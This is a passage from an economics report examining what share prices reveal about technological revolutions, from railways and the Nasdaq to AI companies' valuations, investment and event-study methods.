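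Models of the oil shock differ widely on how much it lowered share values. Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, cites a model by Wei in which higher energy prices lower share values by only 2%, because energy is a small cost. In Alpanda and Peralta-Alva's model, higher energy prices also lead companies to develop energy-saving equipment, which makes their existing equipment obsolete. This accounts for more than half of the fall in share values. New technology still destroys the value of old capital in this model, but the technology is energy-saving equipment rather than computers.

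Peralta-Alva also tested whether good news about computing could have caused the fall without also having effects that did not occur. In his model, an existing machine is worth less than a new machine of the same kind only if companies have stopped buying that kind, because otherwise buyers would choose the cheaper one. News alone of a future technology could therefore hold share prices down for years only if companies stopped investing in existing technology until the new one arrived. With realistic numbers, companies keep investing and the news has no effect on *q*.

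In the model, the actual arrival of a better technology can lower share prices, but when it matches the real fall, it also doubles investment and sets off a strong boom, whereas the US economy stagnated. Peralta-Alva got closer to the facts by adding a slowdown in the productivity of older methods. This combination lowers share values by 20%, while *q* actually fell by about 50%.

Computing may well have contributed to the crash, but good news alone explains it poorly. Every broad industry lost at least 30% of its market value between 1972 and 1974. Productivity also grew only about a third as fast from 1973 to 1989 as it had over the previous 25 years. An observer who took the crash as a forecast of stagnation would have been right for more than a decade, and the level of share prices would have given them no reason to expect a computer boom after that.

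### Why shares may rise and then fall

A new technology can also raise share prices first and lower them later. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains this pattern without assuming that investors make mistakes. It argues that uncertainty raises prices at first, then lowers them as the technology spreads.

At first, uncertainty makes a share more valuable. The earlier $100 share had a payout of $5, a discount rate of 7% and payout growth of 2%. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the share is worth $71 at 0% and $167 at 4%, or $119 on average. Expected growth is still 2%, but the possible gain is larger than the possible loss because growth compounds.

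Share prices can be used to infer a technology's expected payoff as long as its success has little effect on investors' other income. Suppose a share will pay $200 if a technology succeeds and $50 if it fails, with equal chances, and a future dollar is worth 75 cents today in both cases. The share costs $93.75. Now suppose the whole economy has adopted the technology. If it succeeds, everyone is rich and a future dollar is worth only 50 cents today. If it fails, everyone is poorer and a future dollar is worth $1. The share then costs 0.5 × 200 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 50 × 1 = $75. The expected payment is still $125, but the price is lower because most of that money comes when people are rich and need it least. A safe bond paying $1 would still cost 75 cents, so the share price would fall without any change in bond yields.

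In Pástor and Veronesi's model, a few companies try out the new technology, and investors learn from the results how much it raises productivity. After eight years, investors decide whether the rest of the economy should adopt it. Adoption is irreversible and costs 10% of the economy's capital, so they go ahead only if the expected gain is large enough.

Good news about the technology raises the pioneers' expected profits, which pushes their share prices up. It also makes adoption more likely, so the technology's risk increasingly becomes a risk to the whole economy, which pushes prices down. The first effect is usually stronger early in the boom, and the second near its end.

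The formulas for the pioneers' value show how large the reversal can be. If σ is the remaining uncertainty about the annual productivity gain, it multiplies their value by

exp(½*A*²σ²) if the economy does not adopt the technology, and

exp(½*A*²(1 − 2θ)σ²) if it does.

*A* is roughly the number of years over which the gain compounds. θ measures how fast extra money loses its value and, here, also investors' dislike of risk. Pástor and Veronesi's main example has θ = 4 and implies that *A* is about 18 and σ about 3.5 percentage points. With these values, uncertainty raises the pioneers' value by 22% if the economy doesn't adopt their technology and lowers it by 75% if it does. If the expected gain is at the threshold, the pioneers are worth only a fifth as much with adoption as without it.

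Pástor and Veronesi ran the model 50,000 times. The economy adopted the technology in about 2% of runs, and in those runs the pioneers' share prices typically rose and then fell over about five years. Investors did not expect the fall. Across all runs, including those in which the technology failed, they earned the returns they expected. Historians see a pattern of booms and crashes because they study only technologies that succeeded.

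A falling share price may therefore mean that investors have become more confident that a technology will transform the economy. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) applies this idea to AI shares. An observer who knows only the price cannot tell whether it fell for this reason or because investors were disappointed.

### American railways and the internet

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American railways from 1830 to 1861 and on the internet from 1992 to 2005. For the internet period, they represented the new industry with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index and the rest of the economy with shares on two older exchanges, NYSE and Amex. Their main measure of economy-wide risk was beta, the percentage by which the new industry's shares tend to move when other shares move by 1%.

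| | Railways | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the new industry's shares | 58%, June 1853 to October 1857 | 78%, March 2000 to October 2002 |
| Beta of the new industry | 0.2 in 1850, 1.8 in 1856 | 1.0 in 1997, 2.0 in mid-2002 |
| Volatility of the new industry's shares | 33.5% in 1857 | 11% in 1995, 47% in 2002 |
| Volatility of other shares | 23.1% in 1857 | 8% in 1995, 21% in 2002 |
| Date of wide adoption, according to the model | About 1857 | 2002 |

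In the 1830s and 1840s, it was unclear whether railways would replace canals and wagons. Skeptics thought sparks from the engines would set fire to fields, and waterways still carried most freight in the late 1840s. In 1846 investors paid 24.9 times annual dividends for railway shares, compared with 14.0 times for other shares. They were right that railways would grow. The network expanded from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 miles in 1860, when railways were the preferred form of transport. But by 1857 railway shares cost only 6.5 times dividends.

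This is the pattern the model predicts, though the evidence is thin. Pástor and Veronesi had usable monthly returns for at most five railway companies before 1848, and they calculated each beta from 36 months of data. Another possible explanation is the banking panic of 1857, which followed embezzlement at a large finance company and the loss of a shipment of gold at sea. Pástor and Veronesi answer that share prices had started falling, and interest rates rising, months before the panic. That weakens the panic as an explanation, but tighter credit could have hurt railways in particular because they needed so much capital.

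The internet data are much better and match the model closely, but the timing of productivity growth fits less well. In the model, productivity accelerates only after wide adoption, which, judging by share prices, came in 2002. Pástor and Veronesi point out that total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year up to 2002 and by 2.5% a year in 2004 and 2005. Yet labor productivity had already accelerated around 1995. Either the internet was a separate revolution from the computer, or much of the economy was already benefiting from the technology while, according to the model, investors still doubted that it would be widely adopted.

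A study of individual companies by Bharath and Viswanathan, which Pástor and Veronesi describe, provides better support. It covers 252 traditional companies that launched commercial websites between 1995 and 2004. Company-specific risk rose for those that launched before March 2000, while later adopters became more exposed to market-wide risk. A theory of investor mania would not predict that difference.

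Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that their model has no investment boom, because the pioneers use almost no capital. In the 1990s, however, telecommunications companies spent billions of dollars on optical fiber that was still unused years later. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrational investors may have contributed to the overbuilding and the share prices.

### Whether the Nasdaq was a bubble

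The Nasdaq index rose about 4.5-fold, from 1,114 in August 1996 to 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, and was back at 1,114 in October 2002. In June 2000, before the crash was over, *Evaluating the Stock Market* (Trehan 2000) described a debate between economists who saw a bubble built on false hopes and others who thought information technology might justify the prices.

At the peak, Nasdaq companies were worth 8.55 times their book value (shareholders' equity in their accounts). In the 2004 draft of *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (final version 2006), Pástor and Veronesi asked what investors would have had to believe to pay that much. In one of their examples, investors require an equity premium of 3%. They expect Nasdaq companies' annual profits, as a share of book value, to be three percentage points higher than those of other companies until strong competition arrives, after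 20 years on average.

If investors are certain about average profitability, these beliefs justify a price of only 4.87 times book value. If they think it could easily be 3.4 percentage points higher or lower, the model gives 8.55, which matches the actual ratio. With this uncertainty, the model also predicts that share prices will have an annual volatility of about 47%, compared with only about 25% without it. The Nasdaq's actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and 47% over the whole year.

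The calculation shows that high prices alone do not prove investors were irrational, but it doesn't show that they were rational, because many combinations of assumptions fit the price and speculation makes shares volatile too. The assumptions were also generous. Nasdaq companies were then earning about 10% of book value, compared with 18.6% for other listed companies, and in 2001 they lost about 20%. If strong competition arrives after 15 years instead of 20, the profit advantage needed to justify the price rises from three percentage points to five. For Amazon it is ten points, and Amazon had just lost more than its book value in a year.

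Pástor and Veronesi discuss Ofek and Richardson's argument that internet companies' earnings would have had to grow implausibly fast to justify their prices. That calculation leaves out uncertainty about growth, which lowers the average growth rate needed to justify a given price. In Pástor and Veronesi's example, a share priced at 50 times its dividend, with a discount rate of 20%, needs dividends to grow at 18% a year forever if growth is certain, but at an average of only 13% if it is uncertain. However, the lower figure depends heavily on the most optimistic cases, in which dividends grow at almost 20% a year forever.

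The clearest pricing errors involved pairs of related shares, because they can be spotted without a model of growth. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, studied the computer-network company 3Com, which sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public in March 2000. 3Com planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm shares ended their first day at about $95, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $143. It cost about $82. Traders who noticed the error found it hard to borrow Palm shares to bet against them. Ofek and Richardson blame similar obstacles for the high prices of internet shares in general, because pessimists could do little to offset optimists' buying. Palm was a tiny part of the Nasdaq, but its price shows that well-informed traders did not always correct mistakes.

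Later returns make Nasdaq prices around 2000 look less mistaken. TheMoneyIllusion's *Nasdaq vs. safe investments* estimates that someone who bought the index at its peak and reinvested the dividends had earned about 78% almost two decades later. Someone who bought at the end of 1999 had earned about 121%, compared with roughly 37% from short-term government debt. Those returns are poor for so much risk, but the investment still made money. They also depend partly on companies that joined the index after 2000, such as Google, so they do not show that investors had priced the companies of 2000 correctly.

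### Direction and timing

Since the Second World War, rises in share prices have tended to come before rises in productivity. *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations* (Beaudry and Portier, 2006) used US data to estimate separately the surprise that moves share prices without changing productivity in the same quarter and the surprise that explains lasting changes in productivity. The two were almost identical, though the method did not require them to be related. Productivity began to rise a few years after share prices did. Beaudry and Portier concluded that investors learn about new technology early, and that such news accounts for about half of business-cycle fluctuations.

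Barsky and Sims (2011), in *News Shocks and Business Cycles*, disputed the earlier study's claim that news about future technology causes booms. They measured news as the surprise that best predicts productivity over the next ten years without changing current productivity. Good news of this kind raises share prices and consumption, but output, investment and hours worked fall at first, which makes it a doubtful cause of booms. Both studies still found that good news about future productivity tends to raise share prices, which is the result that matters for forecasting.

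This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, partly because revisions to the productivity data can change such results, as Kurmann and Sims showed. US productivity growth also had only two large, lasting shifts between the Second World War and 2000. In the first, share prices crashed in 1973–74 and productivity then grew slowly for two decades, which supports Beaudry and Portier's pattern. But if Hobijn and Jovanovic are right, investors sold because they expected a technological revolution, and the crash cannot have been mainly a correct forecast of both stagnation and a computer boom.

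In the 1990s, stock prices initially moved in the right direction. The Nasdaq began its steep rise in 1996, more than three years before professional forecasters substantially raised their productivity forecasts. It then lost more than three-quarters of its value just as productivity growth was speeding up. Railway valuations, too, were already falling before the great expansion of the 1850s. Share prices have shown fairly well that investors thought a technology was promising, but they have been a poor guide to when it would affect the economy.

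### How large a boom prices implied

In 1999, Greenwood and Jovanovic said that the market's recent rise, if it was a forecast, implied faster growth in profits. It would also imply faster growth in output and productivity if other things, such as capital's share of income, stayed the same. Productivity growth did speed up, but by far too little to explain the rise in prices. Ten years of faster growth left output per hour about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. If payouts to shareholders rose in proportion, that justified a rise of about 15% in share prices.

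Total share values roughly tripled relative to GDP between 1974 and 1996. Starting from a 7% discount rate, the price of the $100 share would triple if investors expected payouts to grow 3.3 percentage points faster forever, or if they accepted a return 3.3 points lower. Pástor and Veronesi estimate that the equity premium fell from about 5% at the end of 1994 to 1.8% at the end of 1999. That fall alone would nearly triple the share's price.

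Pástor and Veronesi derived those estimates from share prices by assuming that NYSE and Amex shares were fairly priced, so the estimates are not conclusive. Still, they show how easily an observer could mistake a greater willingness to hold shares for a forecast of rapid growth. Share prices have probably revealed the size of technology booms less well than their direction, timing or winners.

### Picking the winners

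Investors have a better record of recognizing which inventions matter. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou, Seru and Stoffman (2017) valued US patents from 1926 to 2010 by how each company's share price moved relative to the market in the few days after a patent was granted. Most of this movement is unrelated to the patent, so they estimated and removed the noise, then multiplied the remainder by the company's market value to get the patent's value in dollars.

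Patents that investors valued more highly received more citations from later patents. Companies with valuable patents also grew faster over the following years, while competitors without them tended to shrink. Investors could evidently tell something about an invention's importance within days. But the method compares patents with one another, so it would work just as well if investors overvalued every patent by the same proportion. It also mostly measures profits for the owner.

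*Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (Nicholas 2008) uses patents to study the stock market boom of the 1920s, when electricity and the car were spreading. Nicholas measured a patent's quality partly by how often inventors cited it decades later. Investors valued companies' patents more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and they took into account the patents' quality as well as their number. After the crash of 1929, the value of patents did not fall significantly relative to that of buildings and machines. Nicholas concludes that innovation helped drive the boom, and that the crash did not happen mainly because investors realized the new technology was worthless.

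Jovanovic reaches a similar view by grouping companies by the decade in which they joined the stock market. By 1998, those that joined in the 1920s were worth almost $1.5 trillion, far more than those from any other decade before the 1960s. They were worth almost as much as those that joined in the 1970s, when nearly four times as much was invested. He finds that overvaluation in the 1920s was concentrated among older companies. This evidence supports the investors' choice of companies more than the prices they paid. Real share prices fell by about 80% in the three years after the 1929 peak, and many buyers could not hold their shares until 1998.

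Choosing among the new companies was much harder. At the Nasdaq's peak, investors valued Yahoo at 78 times its book value and Amazon at 88 times. Amazon became one of the world's most valuable companies, while Verizon bought Yahoo's main business for about $4.5 billion in 2017. Pástor and Veronesi calculated that Yahoo's price was consistent with a one in 152 chance that it would be as profitable over the next 12 years as Microsoft had been over the previous 12. Investors paying such a price are betting on a small chance of enormous success, so one company's failure is weak evidence that they were wrong.

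Such bets produce many losers. Chun et al. (2008), in *Creative destruction and firm-specific performance heterogeneity*, found that companies' returns differed more from one another in US industries that used information technology more intensively. Chun, Kim and Morck (2013), in *Productivity Growth and Stock Returns*, add that innovation does not always benefit investors, even those who own the whole market. In the model of Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2021), in *Left Behind*, innovators keep some of the gains even when outside investors own shares in the innovating companies. A stock index can therefore rise by less than the value a new technology creates, or fall, even when investors have judged the technology correctly.

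## Reading growth expectations from AI share prices and investment

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. By 4 December they cost about $126, which valued the company at $2.26 trillion including employees' share options, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Is a Must-Own Stock* (2026). Investors who pay that much must think the company could grow very fast. They need not expect the same of the economy, because a company can become enormous while the economy grows at its usual pace. Faster economic growth can even lower share prices.

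### Who receives the gains

The companies that build transformative AI might not keep much of the profit. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, that other developers might promise to give away very large profits, and that a government might seize a company whose technology was valuable enough. Competition could also limit profits, because if several developers sell equally good models, prices fall towards cost and customers keep most of the benefit.

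Some of the likely winners are also missing from the stock market. In 2023 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed, so index investors owned them only through stakes held by companies such as Microsoft and Google. Anthropic has since listed, but OpenAI is still private, and its latest valuation target was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

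AI share prices also respond to news about which company is ahead. On 4 December 2026 investors learned that OpenAI's annualized revenue, about $50 billion, was almost 20% below its internal target. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that the chipmakers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell by around 8% that day while Anthropic rose by 4.1%. An index of AI shares would have fallen, even though part of the news was only that one developer was losing ground to another.

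Fear of extinction also makes share prices harder to interpret, because shares would be worthless if nobody survived. Anthropic warned in its share-offering filing that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Suppose a share would cost $100 in a world without AI and $130 if investors were sure that AI would be safe. If they see a 25% chance that AI soon kills everyone, the share costs $97.50. That is close to the price without AI, even though investors are certain that AI will transform the world, for better or worse. Bond yields, by contrast, rise both when investors expect safe, transformative AI and when they fear extinction.

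### Faster growth and the discount rate

Even if listed companies receive their full share of the gains and nobody fears extinction, faster growth does not always raise share prices. The discount rate for shares is the safe real interest rate *r* plus the equity premium, so if dividends grow at the same rate *g* as the economy,

price / dividend = 1 / (*r* + premium − *g*)

Growth also affects *r*, which equals ρ + θ*g* under the Ramsey rule. An extra percentage point of growth therefore adds one point to dividend growth and θ points to the discount rate. The table assumes that ρ is 2% and the premium is 3%.

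| θ | Real interest rate when growth is 2% | Real interest rate when growth is 4% | Price/dividend when growth is 2% | Price/dividend when growth is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 4% | 25 | 33 |
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 6% | 10% | 14 | 11 |

The ratio rises with growth if θ is below 1 and falls if θ is above 1. Economists have not settled which case is right. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists often assume θ is above 1, while specialists in asset prices typically assume it is below 1.

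One sentence in their 2023 draft reverses this condition, linking faster growth to lower share prices when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (1/θ) is greater than one. Their example is correct. It uses an elasticity of 0.1, which Best and colleagues (2020) estimated from mortgage borrowers' choices, so θ is 10 and share prices fall strongly on news of faster growth. But the draft's own comparisons of growth forecasts with interest rates gave an average θ of 0.53, and at that value share prices would rise.

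The formula gives no finite price for explosive growth if θ is low. With θ = 0.5, permanent growth of 10% makes the discount rate equal to the growth rate, so the price is infinite. With θ = 2, permanent growth of 30% gives a ratio of only 3. Investors who were sure of an AI boom might therefore pay far more or far less for shares than they do now.

The equity premium may change too, and in Maresca's model it more than triples. A much smaller rise would reverse the result for θ = 0.5. If growth rises from 2% to 4% and the premium from 3% to 6%, the ratio falls from 25 to 17.

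All of this concerns the stock market as a whole, whereas a single company's dividends can grow faster without affecting interest rates. With θ = 2 and an economy growing at 2%, a company whose dividends grow at 4% is worth 20 times its dividend, compared with 14 times for an ordinary company. So when AI shares are expensive relative to other shares, the simplest explanation is that investors expect AI companies to take a larger share of all profits.

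### What technology companies' investment implies

Companies also reveal what they expect by how much they spend. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
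| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the five companies spend some of this money outside the United States.

In the paper's model, companies buy chips and data centers until another dollar's worth would only just cover its cost and the return investors require. If AI becomes twice as productive, twice as much equipment pays for itself. The amount of equipment companies want therefore shows how productive they think AI has become.

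Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts four years, so companies replace a quarter of it each year. If the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 was just enough for replacement, they owned equipment worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend $2,452 billion in total. Suppose they use it to replace a year's worn-out equipment, expand their stock *M*-fold, and then maintain the larger stock for three years:

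2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (*M* − 1) + 0.75*M*]

This gives an *M* of about 2.7. If AI has not become at least 2.7 times as productive, the companies will lose money on the investment. The return investors require does not affect the result, as long as it stays constant.

The AI sector was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so the increase adds roughly 5% to GDP by 2030, or less than one percentage point a year. Wachter and Wachter cite a far lower estimate from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicted in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

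The paper's more dramatic results require further booms. It assumes a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. The growth rates in the table spread each scenario's total over seven years.

| Further booms | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | Added to annual growth (percentage points) | AI sector's share of output | Annual AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
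| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.6 | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 6.8 | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a boom will come. The investment figures therefore support the 5%, while the 20% and 58% come mostly from this assumption. Even with two further booms, which the paper calls a "singularity", total growth would be about 9% a year, well below the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth.

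Investment does differ between the scenarios. Without another boom, annual spending falls to less than half its 2027 level. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will reach about $1.6 trillion in 2031. That would fit one or two further booms, although the bank's figure covers more companies.

Most of this evidence reflects the views of managers at a few companies. Kalyani and Li (2026) found in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* that growth in US listed companies' capital and research spending came entirely from the largest companies that spoke positively about AI to investors. These managers may be wrong about AI, as telecommunications companies were about demand for optical fiber in the 1990s.

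The companies may also be competing for the same customers. If five companies each see a 40% chance of winning a market worth $100 billion, each might spend up to $40 billion, and together they could spend twice what the market is worth. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company separately, and get productivity increases ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This does not really answer the objection, because a company will also expand if it expects to take customers from its rivals. Companies with little competition might instead hold back investment to keep prices high, which would make the estimate too low.

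The spending figures are imprecise because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) pointed out in July, they include investment unrelated to AI and do not fully capture the data centers that companies lease. The unrelated investment matters little. Suppose half of the 2022 spending went on things like warehouses, and that amount has stayed constant since. The productivity increase is then 4.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold, but in a sector half as large, so the effect on GDP is the same. Leased data centers matter more, because leaving them out understates how much equipment companies want.

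Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer expected growth after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost about 94 times annual dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. They add an assumed equity premium of 5% to the 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% and round the sum to 8%. They then subtract the dividend yield and conclude that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year in the long run. In their model, this growth rate corresponds to a 4% chance of a new boom each year.

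The 7% depends heavily on the assumed premium. A premium of 1.8%, Pástor and Veronesi's estimate for the end of 1999, implies growth of only 3.4%. US companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, which the dividend yield leaves out. If total payouts are twice as large as dividends, a 5% premium implies growth of 5.6%.

The paper also calculates how such booms would affect interest rates, using a θ of 1 and a separate, higher level of risk aversion. Once AI makes up nearly the whole economy, the 4% annual chance of a boom raises expected growth by about 3.7 percentage points. The safe real rate rises by only half a point because uncertainty about growth leads people to save more. The equity premium rises by about three points. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower US yields by 20 to 40 basis points.

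In these calculations, the ratio of share prices to payouts is the same with and without AI, as in the θ = 1 row of the earlier table. This casts doubt on using the same kind of ratio to estimate how much growth AI will bring.

### Working back from Anthropic's valuation

To see what a valuation requires, an observer can work back from it to future revenue:

revenue needed = value today × (1 + required return)^years / (price-to-profit ratio × profit margin)

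Suppose investors want a 12% annual return from Anthropic, and the company pays no dividends and issues no more shares. Its $2.26 trillion value then has to grow to $3.98 trillion in five years. If investors in late 2031 pay 25 times annual profit, the company needs an annual profit of $159 billion. If profit is 25% of revenue, it needs annual revenue of about $640 billion.

Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*, so it would have to grow by about 51% a year. Other assumptions give very different answers:

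| Profit margin in 2031 | Revenue needed at 25 times profit | Revenue needed at 40 times profit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,060 billion | $660 billion |
| 25% | $640 billion | $400 billion |
| 35% | $460 billion | $280 billion |

The data company PitchBook (2026) made a similar calculation for Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion. It found that the company would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40–50%. With a gross margin below 35%, the company would be worth 70–81% less.

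Margins are hard to predict because computing is so expensive. Computing cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48% in the second, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion for that quarter. The company has also committed to spending about $452 billion by the end of 2030, mostly on computing. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current annual revenue, so its managers are evidently counting on rapid growth too.

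The share price is volatile. At the offering price of $83, the same assumptions require revenue of only about $420 billion in 2031. Within about two weeks, the shares fell as low as $73.85 and then rose to $126. Investors are unlikely to have learned enough in that time to raise a sensible five-year revenue forecast by half.

Even $640 billion is only about 2% of US GDP. If all of it were new American output, it would add roughly 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over five years. The effect could be much larger, because customers may gain far more than they pay. If they gained $5 for every dollar of revenue, their gains would equal about 10% of GDP. The effect could also be close to zero if customers spent that much less on other software.

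The $640 billion is also an average over very different futures. A one-in-five chance of $3.2 trillion in revenue, with the company otherwise worthless, would justify the same price. Anthropic's valuation is therefore consistent with either near-certain commercial success in an ordinary economy or a small chance of something much bigger.

Wang and Chen argue that whether AI shares are overpriced should be judged separately for different parts of the industry. Chipmakers already earn large profits, and Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter. The prices of model developers and AI start-ups depend much more on profits that may never come. Any such judgment, however, faces the joint-hypothesis problem, because it relies on an assumed model of how shares should be priced, which could itself be wrong.

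### AI shares as insurance

Investors may also buy AI shares to protect themselves against losses from AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that might lose much of its income to AI. Its best protection would be to own the AI companies that profit, but many are private or do not exist yet. The household buys listed AI shares instead, which pushes up their price.

In the paper's main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household ends up with 25% less. The dividends of listed AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by 20%. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household, being poorer, values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before.

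| Annual chance of the advance | Price/dividend, AI shares | Price/dividend, other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The ratio rises because the household fears losing part of its share of consumption. If it kept its full share, Chen's formula would give AI shares a ratio of about 9 when the annual chance of an advance is 1%, slightly less than if there were no chance of one. The dividends would be just as large, but they would be worth less to the household because it would already be rich when they arrived. The risk of extinction lowers the ratio, because the shares can't insure a household that doesn't survive. If one in five such advances killed everyone, the ratio would fall from 26.5 to 20.5.

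In this model, high AI share prices still partly reflect expected growth, because the advance raises total output. But a 1% annual chance of a 50% jump in output is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others relative to dividends, while adding only half a percentage point to expected growth.

Chen had AI agents write most of the paper, and the human-written preface warns that one proposition is incorrect as written. That proposition concerns whether households would try to block AI development, so it does not affect the price calculations.

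A bigger weakness is the lack of direct evidence that investors use AI shares this way. The paper notes that the Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster earnings growth explains part of that gap. People whose wages are most at risk may also own too few shares to affect prices much.

The theory predicts that when private AI companies list their shares, the extra value of other AI shares will shrink because investors gain better insurance. The Nasdaq fell by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing on 19 November, according to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). That fits the prediction, but investors were also worried about how companies were financing AI and whether the spending would pay off.

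### What dividend futures could add

A share price combines dividends from next year with those from the distant future. Dividend futures separate them by date. Someone who buys a contract for 2036 agrees on a price now, pays it after 2036 ends, and receives whatever dividends the companies in a share index paid during that year. The buyer hands over no money until then and so needs no compensation for waiting. This removes the safe interest rate from the calculation, and with it the reason that faster growth can lower share prices:

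futures price = expected dividend / (1 + risk premium)^years

Suppose an index pays $100 in dividends this year and the contract for its dividends ten years ahead costs $134. If investors ignored risk, these figures would imply that they expect dividends to grow by 3% a year. With a risk premium of 3% a year, expected growth is 6.1%, or about 4% after subtracting inflation of 2%. An observer could also compare contracts for successive years to estimate when investors expect growth to speed up.

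Estimating growth expectations from dividend futures still requires a model of the risk premium, and AI might change that premium. The futures also reach only about ten years ahead. If dividends grow by 7% a year and the discount rate is 8%, as Wachter and Wachter assume, the next ten years of dividends account for only about a tenth of the S&P 500's value. Companies may also hold dividends down during a boom to pay for data centers, so dividend futures prices could stay low even if investors expected AI to make those companies extremely profitable.

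## Designing an event study of AI news

An event study measures how a price changes around a certain kind of news, instead of interpreting the price's level. Fama traces the method to a 1969 paper he wrote with Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll about stock splits, in which a company divides each share into several cheaper ones. Earlier researchers had judged market efficiency by whether one price change helped predict the next. According to *FFJR*, a textbook chapter named after the four economists' initials, the 1969 paper examined how quickly prices adjust to a specific kind of information.

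To run an event study, a researcher chooses the news, dates it, picks an asset and decides how many days around each date to include. The researcher then estimates how the price would have moved without the news, tests whether the difference from the actual movement could be due to chance, and interprets the result.

### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. At 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, because too many people wanted to sell. Shares in the three other main contractors kept trading. In *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, Maloney and Mulherin (2003) compared each company's return that day with its returns over the previous three months.

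| Company | Return on the day | Standard deviation of daily returns | Standard deviations from average | Share of sales to NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | −11.9% | 1.9% | 6.5 | 18% |
| Martin Marietta | −3.3% | 1.8% | 1.9 | 11% |
| Lockheed | −2.1% | 1.4% | 1.6 | 9% |
| Rockwell | −2.5% | 1.8% | 1.4 | 12% |

A presidential commission took more than four months to conclude that seals in Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold. Investors had apparently singled out the company within hours. Blose and colleagues (1996), in *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, also found that investors identified Thiokol as the company most likely to suffer, but within days rather than hours.

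Thiokol depended more on the shuttle than the others, so its shares might have fallen furthest even if nobody blamed it. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this dependence would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005) adds that Thiokol also made airbags, salt and chemicals, and that analysts at the time thought the market had overreacted. But the $200 million fall in Thiokol's market value roughly matched its later losses, which included $17 million in settlements and forfeited payments, about $40 million in profit forgone on repairs, and perhaps $150 million in profit on a contract it stopped bidding for.

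The case suits the method unusually well because Maloney and Mulherin knew the minute of the explosion, nobody had traded on it in advance, and the other three contractors showed how investors treated companies that were not at fault. AI news has few of these advantages. Even with them, Maloney and Mulherin could not find out which traders had brought the information to the market.

### Choosing the news

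Researchers mostly use the release dates of new AI models. Andrews and Farboodi chose them because a release gives investors information about the pace of progress and is less directly linked to company finances than, say, an earnings report. Their list has 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, all for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Models from these four companies most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models.

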